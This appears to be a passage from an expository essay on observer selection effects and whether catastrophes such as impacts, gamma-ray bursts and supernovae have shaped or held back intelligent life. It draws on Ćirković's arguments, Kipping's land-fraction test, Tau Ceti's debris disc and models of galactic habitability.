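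Ćirković is right that any observers will find a strong enough pump in their past. This selection effect guarantees that a planet's history was sufficient to produce its observers, but not that it included several mass extinctions, unless intelligence requires them. If intelligence can evolve without them, a past with none would also have been "strong enough", and some observers would find such a past. Earth's record shows that intelligence can arise on a planet with mass extinctions, but not whether it would have arisen sooner, later or never without them.

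### Would other observers have arisen?

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that if evolution and the ageing of stars are not directly connected, it would be a strange coincidence for humans to appear about halfway through the Sun's 10-billion-year life. He concluded that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, because it requires one or two very improbable "hard steps". Most planets would therefore never produce observers, and the few that do would tend to produce them late.

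In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose that there may be no hard steps. They consider the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, cells with nuclei, multicellular animals and humans. The main reason for thinking these steps improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. But other lineages may have taken the same step and then died out without leaving a recognisable trace. The first lineage to succeed may also have occupied the available niches, or changed the environment so much that no other could repeat the step. Early photosynthesis, for example, added oxygen to the air and destroyed the conditions in which life began.

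They attribute our late arrival to the slow development of a suitable environment. Humans need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 percent of Earth's history. Before then, nothing with our oxygen needs could have lived here, no matter how easily intelligence evolves.

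Mills and colleagues do not claim to disprove Carter's model, and the candidate steps are spaced fairly evenly through time, as it predicts. But their alternative weakens the inference that intelligence is improbable because humans appeared late and only once. This makes it more plausible that other observers could have arisen on Earth if an asteroid had missed, though it doesn't establish when. Earth had sufficient oxygen for hundreds of millions of years before the Chicxulub impact, and no known species built a civilisation in that time. Mills and colleagues add that traces of a very old industrial civilisation might be hard to recognise. They also leave open whether Earth's atmosphere developed at a typical pace.

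In a related argument, Carter held that we can't infer how easily life begins from its existence on Earth, since we could only find ourselves on a planet where it began. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) reports an objection by Whitmire, who thinks Carter should have asked how probable life on Earth was before anyone knew it existed. On that approach, life on Earth is evidence that life begins easily. This disagreement resembles the one over whether our survival is evidence of low risk.

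### A test with one planet

Kipping's *What to make of the Earth's curiously intermediate land fraction?* shows how much can be learned about a Goldilocks property from a single inhabited planet. Land covers 29.2 percent of Earth's surface. Kipping compares four models of how a planet's chance of producing observers might depend on f, its share of land. In the first model the chance rises with land, in the second it rises with ocean, in the third it is highest for an equal mix, and in the fourth it doesn't depend on f.

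Each model needs an assumption about how f varies among rocky planets in general. Kipping mainly uses a distribution in which planets are more likely to be nearly all land or nearly all ocean than a mixture, and repeats the calculation with every value equally likely. Combining either distribution with a model gives the values of f that observers should expect on their own planets. The best model is the one that makes 0.292 most probable. The table gives each model's support relative to the one in which land makes no difference.

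| Model | Chance of observers proportional to | Support if extremes are common | Support if all values are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| More land is better | f | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| More ocean is better | 1 − f | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| An equal mix is best | f(1 − f) | 1.65 | 1.24 |
| Land makes no difference | constant | 1 | 1 |

Kipping treats a ratio of 10 between two models as strong evidence. The largest ratio here is 2.83, favoring the equal-mix model over the one with more land. The paper says the equal-mix model wins every comparison under either assumption, but when all values of f are equally likely, the ratio slightly favors the ocean model, by 1.14 to 1. Earth is strong evidence against more extreme models, such as one in which half of inhabited planets are at least 82 percent land.

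More inhabited planets would help distinguish the models, but which model they favored would depend on how land varies among planets without observers, which we cannot learn from Earth. If extreme shares of land are common among those planets, about 15 inhabited planets with Earth's share, including Earth, would be strong evidence for the equal-mix model over the ocean model. If all shares are equally likely, slightly more such inhabited planets would be strong evidence for the ocean model instead.

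The method also cannot measure how rare observers are, because each model specifies only the relative chance of observers on different planets. If every planet were a million times less likely to produce observers, all the figures in the table would stay the same.

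## What other planetary systems and models of the Galaxy can show

Ćirković argues that only astrobiology can show whether Earth's catastrophes were typical, and that "no amount of armchair theorizing" can replace it. Astronomers can observe a star's surroundings whether or not anyone lives there, so a survey of nearby stars avoids the selection effect that skews the evidence from Earth's history.

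### Tau Ceti

Ćirković's example is Tau Ceti, a Sun-like star 12 light-years away. It has a debris disc, which is a belt of dust, comets and asteroids like the Kuiper Belt beyond Neptune. The comets and asteroids are too small for telescopes to see, but their collisions keep producing dust, which glows faintly.

Greaves, Wyatt and colleagues (2004), in *The debris disc around τ Ceti*, published an image of the disc, which extends about 55 times as far from its star as Earth is from the Sun. They estimated from a model of the dust that colliding bodies up to 10 kilometres in size have a total mass of about 1.2 Earths, compared with 0.1 Earths in the Kuiper Belt.

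Ćirković inferred that any terrestrial planet there suffers much heavier bombardment than Earth has. The discoverers had expected the same, and SpaceDaily (2004) reported their view that devastating collisions would prevent life as we know it and that Earth's tranquil surroundings may be more unusual than people had realised. Taken at face value, Ćirković's example favours the rare Earth hypothesis, though one star is not enough to establish what is typical.

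Later observations confirmed the disc but revised many of the details. Lawler, Di Francesco and colleagues (2014), in *The Debris Disk of Solar Analogue τ Ceti*, found that a narrow ring did not fit images from the Herschel space telescope. The belt is wide, with an inner edge between 1 and 10 AU. MacGregor, Lawler and colleagues (2016), in *ALMA Observations of the Debris Disk of Solar Analogue τ Ceti*, put the inner edge at about 6 AU, with a large uncertainty. They also thought background sources had probably contaminated the 2004 measurement. A newer measurement is about a fifth lower, although the error ranges overlap.

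How Tau Ceti's disc compares with the Solar System's is less certain than the disc's existence. Holland, Matthews and colleagues (2017), in *SONS*, a survey of nearby debris discs, estimated that Tau Ceti has about 20 times as much dust as the Kuiper Belt. The figures in Wood, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *HST Observations of HD 166620 and τ Ceti*, which are based on a much lower recent estimate for the Solar System, imply a ratio of about 250. Even so, Tau Ceti's disc is the least massive in the SONS survey, which mostly targeted stars with known discs.

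Ćirković stressed that Tau Ceti has kept this disc despite being about twice as old as the Sun, but the star's age is also uncertain. Lawler's and MacGregor's teams used 5.8 billion years, while Wood and colleagues adopt 9 ± 1 billion years, from a study of the star's oscillations. The Sun is 4.6 billion years old, so Tau Ceti could be about twice its age or only about a quarter older.

Ćirković also wrote that the system contains planets, but the evidence for them is still disputed. Mikko Tuomi and colleagues reported the first evidence in 2013, when they proposed five planets. In 2017 Fabo Feng and colleagues, from the same team, proposed four, with different orbits. Figueira, Faria and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive study on radial velocity signals using ESPRESSO*, looked for the wobble that an orbiting planet gives its star and found no conclusive evidence of any planet. Their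 data should have revealed the proposed planet with a 162-day orbit, but did not. A possible signal at 20 days could come from the star's rotation, which takes about 42 days.

A planet like Earth could still be there, because in the habitable zone, where a planet could have liquid water, the search could detect only planets of at least 2 to 5 Earth masses. This improves on the limit of 5.4 Earth masses for the middle of the zone, which *SPORES-HWO. II. Limits on Planetary Companions of Future High-contrast Imaging Targets* (Harada, Dressing and colleagues, 2024) derived from older data. Both limits are on minimum mass, so the limits on true mass are higher if we see the planets' orbits nearly face-on, as we see the disc.

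### From dust to impacts

Even a perfect measurement of Tau Ceti's dust would not give the impact rate on an inner planet, because the number of comets does not follow directly from the amount of dust. Greaves and Wyatt (2010), in *Debris discs and comet populations around Sun-like stars*, explain that in a dense disc, collisions both make and destroy dust, so the amount of dust is proportional to the number of comets. In a sparse disc, starlight slows the grains, so they spiral inwards before they can collide. The amount of dust then varies with the square of the number of comets, so a disc with 100 times as much dust may have only 10 times as many comets.

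Interstellar dust may also produce some of Tau Ceti's dust by knocking it off comets. Wood and colleagues used the Hubble Space Telescope to show that the star's wind is less than a tenth as strong as the Sun's. The protective bubble that this wind blows in the interstellar gas reaches at most 22 AU from the star on the side facing the gas flow, compared with about 120 AU for the Sun. Part of the outer disc therefore lies outside the bubble, where interstellar dust could strike comets. Existing observations of the disc show no clear sign of this, but nobody has yet modelled what the signs would be.

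Comets are also harmless to an inner planet unless something sends them inwards. In the Solar System, the giant planets do this, and they ejected most of the original Kuiper Belt. The impact rate depends on the number of comets, the fraction that come inwards each year and the chance that one of these hits the planet. If Tau Ceti has 12 times as many comets as the Sun, but the fraction that come inwards each year is a hundredth of the Solar System's, a planet there would suffer about an eighth as many comet impacts as Earth, other things being equal. Lawler and colleagues found that a planet of Neptune's mass or less could orbit stably beyond 5 AU, where the 2013 search would have missed it. Nobody can calculate how many comets reach the inner system without knowing whether such a planet exists.

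Warm dust close to a star would be more direct evidence of collisions near any inner planets. Astronomers rarely find it, but Greaves and Wyatt point out that it does not last long, so its absence does not show that impacts are rare.

### Where the Solar System ranks

Surveys of many stars are better evidence of what is typical. Greaves and Wyatt analysed Spitzer space telescope observations of 176 Sun-like stars and identified dust discs around 33 of them. They ranked the stars by E, the ratio of the dust's brightness to the star's at one infrared wavelength. E ranges from 0.4 to 17 among the detected discs. For the Solar System seen from outside, it would be about 0.01, and at most about 0.02.

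The faintest detected disc is thus at least 20 times brighter than ours, so they had to extrapolate. The brighter discs fit the curve

E = 0.09 × x^(−1.08)

where x is the fraction of stars with at least that much dust. They extended the curve to fainter discs, allowing for the faster fall in dust when comets are few. On this extrapolation, the Sun is among the least dusty tenth of Sun-like stars.

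Other extrapolations are possible. For 24 stars with good data and no detected disc, the average E was 0.03, with an error of 0.02. This fits the extended curve, but these stars might also have as little dust as the Sun, or none.

In *Analysis of the Herschel DEBRIS Sun-like star sample*, Sibthorpe, Kennedy and colleagues (2018) reached a very different ranking, although Greaves and Wyatt were co-authors. They detected discs around 47 of 275 Sun-like stars, or 17 percent. They fitted the data with a model that assumes every star is born with a belt that collisions gradually grind down, and the Kuiper Belt ranked close to the median.

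Neither survey could settle the question by observation. According to Holland and colleagues, Spitzer could typically detect dust that shines with a hundred-thousandth of its star's light, and Herschel could detect dust that shines with a millionth. The Kuiper Belt's dust shines with about a ten-millionth of the Sun's light. Both rankings therefore depend on assumptions about discs that the telescopes could not detect.

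If the Sun is in the quietest tenth, that would be some evidence, independent of Earth's own record, that Earth's catastrophe rate is unusual. To estimate how unusual our system would be, Greaves and Wyatt calculated that about 9 percent of Sun-like stars have a giant planet beyond 3 AU and none closer in. If giant planets and comet numbers are unrelated, only about 1 percent of systems would have both such a planet and as few comets as ours. If giant planets clear comets away, the figure could be as high as 9 percent.

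These percentages are much too large to make intelligent life rare on their own, since one percent of ten billion Sun-like stars is still 100 million. The surveys also provide no data on volcanoes and little on asteroids close to their stars.

A low ranking would also fit the idea that heavy bombardment prevents observers from evolving, because observers would then mostly live in quiet systems, as in the earlier example with many planets. A ranking near the median would not be evidence for this idea. The rare Earth argument also depends on the claim that a planet can be too quiet for intelligence, which neither result would show. Greaves and Wyatt suggest that life might stay simple if impacts were much rarer than on Earth, but observations of debris discs cannot test this.

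### What Earth's age adds

For catastrophes that leave no survivors, a planet's age can provide evidence about the risk that its history cannot. Ćirković's example is vacuum collapse. He objects that Hut and Rees cannot infer from our survival that we are safe from it. Observing other planets would not help either, because the destruction would spread at close to the speed of light and we could not see it happen elsewhere before it reached us.

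The physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom accepted this objection in *Is a Doomsday Catastrophe Likely?* (2005) and proposed a different test. Suppose that such events destroy regions of space at random, and that τ is the average time a region lasts. The probability that a region survives until time t after the Big Bang is then

e^(−t/τ)

If τ is short, few regions last long enough to form planets late, so most observers should live on planets that formed early. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, later than most habitable planets are thought to have formed.

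For example, if τ is 1 billion years, a region is about 60 times as likely to survive for 5 billion years as for 9.1 billion. If τ is 10 billion years, it is only 1.5 times as likely. Tegmark and Bostrom applied this factor to an estimate of when habitable planets formed. They concluded with 95 percent confidence that τ is more than 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9 percent confidence that it is more than 1.1 billion.

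Thomas's argument implies that Hut and Rees did not need this correction, because our survival is itself evidence that the risk is low.

The method does not work for ordinary impacts or eruptions, because a planet faces no such risk before it forms. If observers take 4.5 billion years to evolve, their planet must survive that long whether it formed early or late. The method also leaves out disasters that life survives, so it cannot show whether Earth's mass extinctions were typical.

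### Could catastrophes regulate life across the Galaxy?

In *Astrobiological Phase Transition* (2008), Ćirković and Branislav Vukotić argued that catastrophes had held back life across much of the Galaxy, a claim not made in the 2007 paper. They built on a 1999 proposal by the physicist James Annis to explain why we see no signs of other civilisations.

The main cause would be gamma-ray bursts, which are brief, extremely powerful flashes of radiation. The longer ones come from the collapse of massive stars. A burst aimed at a planet could destroy much of its ozone layer and expose life on the surface to ultraviolet light from its own star. Annis supposed that one burst could kill land life throughout the Galaxy. While bursts are frequent, almost no planet has enough time between them for intelligence to evolve. As bursts become rarer over billions of years, many planets eventually have enough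 time at once.

The change can be fairly abrupt. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence needs 3 billion years without a burst, and that bursts occur at random. If the average interval between bursts is 300 million years, the chance that none occurs in the next 3 billion years is about 1 in 22,000. The chance rises to 5 percent if the average interval is 1 billion years, and to 37 percent if it is 3 billion. Ćirković and Vukotić compared this change to a phase transition, such as freezing.

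On this account, civilisations are absent now because none has had much of a head start, but they may become common. This differs from the rare Earth hypothesis, in which they stay rare. The account also weakens Carter's argument, which assumes that the pace of evolution is unrelated to astronomical processes.

Ćirković and Vukotić simulated the process by giving planets random timescales for evolution and letting bursts reset their progress. In a 2012 model, they divided the Galaxy into cells that could have no life, simple life, complex life or a technological civilisation, and set the probabilities of moving between these states. Such models show what would happen if catastrophes reset life, but cannot confirm that this has happened, because the resets are built into them.

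Charles Lineweaver, Yeshe Fenner and Brad Gibson (2004) modelled the supply of heavy elements, the danger from exploding stars and the time needed for evolution across the Galaxy. They placed its most habitable part in a ring between about 23,000 and 29,000 light-years from the centre, which includes the Sun. Three-quarters of the stars there are older than the Sun, so unless something delayed them, many civilisations could have arisen long before ours.

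Michael Gowanlock, David Patton and Sabine McConnell (2011) simulated stars individually and reached a different result. They estimated that 1.2 percent of all stars have at some time had a planet that could support complex life, and that most of these planets are in the inner Galaxy, where both supernovae and planets are more common. The location of the habitable zone therefore depends heavily on how modelers weigh the danger from supernovae against the number of planets.

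### The threat from bursts and supernovae

Tsvi Piran and Raul Jimenez (2014) estimated a 50 percent chance that a gamma-ray burst had seriously damaged life on Earth in the last 500 million years. They found the inner Galaxy most dangerous and the outskirts safest. In a model by Riccardo Spinelli and colleagues (2021), however, two to five long bursts sterilised the outskirts over the same 500 million years, and the safest region lay between about 6,500 and 26,000 light-years from the centre. Long bursts are more likely where heavy elements are scarce, as they are in the outskirts of today's Galaxy.

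These estimates make bursts a plausible cause of mass extinctions, but causing mass extinctions is not enough for regulation. If a dangerous burst hit Earth in the last 500 million years, complex life survived it. The astrophysicist Brian Thomas and colleagues (2005) calculated that a burst about 6,500 light-years away would remove roughly a third of Earth's ozone, and that much of the damage would last several years. This could kill many species without forcing life to start again. David Sloan, Rafael Alves Batista and Abraham Loeb (2017) concluded that astrophysical events are very unlikely to sterilise a planet, since this would require boiling its oceans.

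Bursts also emit their radiation in narrow beams, so a single burst would miss most of the Galaxy's planets. This makes it harder for bursts to synchronize distant biospheres. A falling burst rate could still give planets everywhere a better chance at about the same time, but the transition would be less sharp than Annis proposed.

Supernovae are more frequent but dangerous only at close range. Neil Gehrels and colleagues (2003) estimated that a supernova would have to be within about 26 light-years to cause serious ozone loss, and that about 1.5 of the main type occur within that distance per billion years. Brian Thomas and Alexander Yelland (2023) raised the lethal distance to about 65 light-years. From a count of nearby massive stars, Alexis Quintana and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 2.5 supernovae occur within that larger distance per billion years. At a constant rate, Earth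 would have experienced about 11 in its history. Each supernova affects only a small neighbourhood, so supernovae can set back life on individual planets but not across most of the Galaxy at once.

### Regulation and agnosticism

In 2007, Ćirković asked whether catastrophes influence evolution on other habitable planets more or less than on Earth, and answered, "We cannot say". This seems to conflict with his 2008 claim that bursts had held back life across the Galaxy.

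The two positions are compatible if they rest on different evidence. The agnosticism applies to inferences from Earth's past, whereas astronomers estimate the rate of bursts by observing other galaxies, including some that may be uninhabited. The 2007 paper also allows that the universe may be more hostile than Earth's record suggests. Astronomers can then test the hypothesis of regulation, though Ćirković had much less evidence for the biological effects of bursts than for their frequency.

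One proposed test is harder to reconcile with the earlier paper. Ćirković and Vukotić predicted that the risk of extinction fell over the history of life on Earth. But the anthropic shadow would produce a similar pattern even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, so by Ćirković's own argument, a decline in Earth's record would be weak evidence for regulation.
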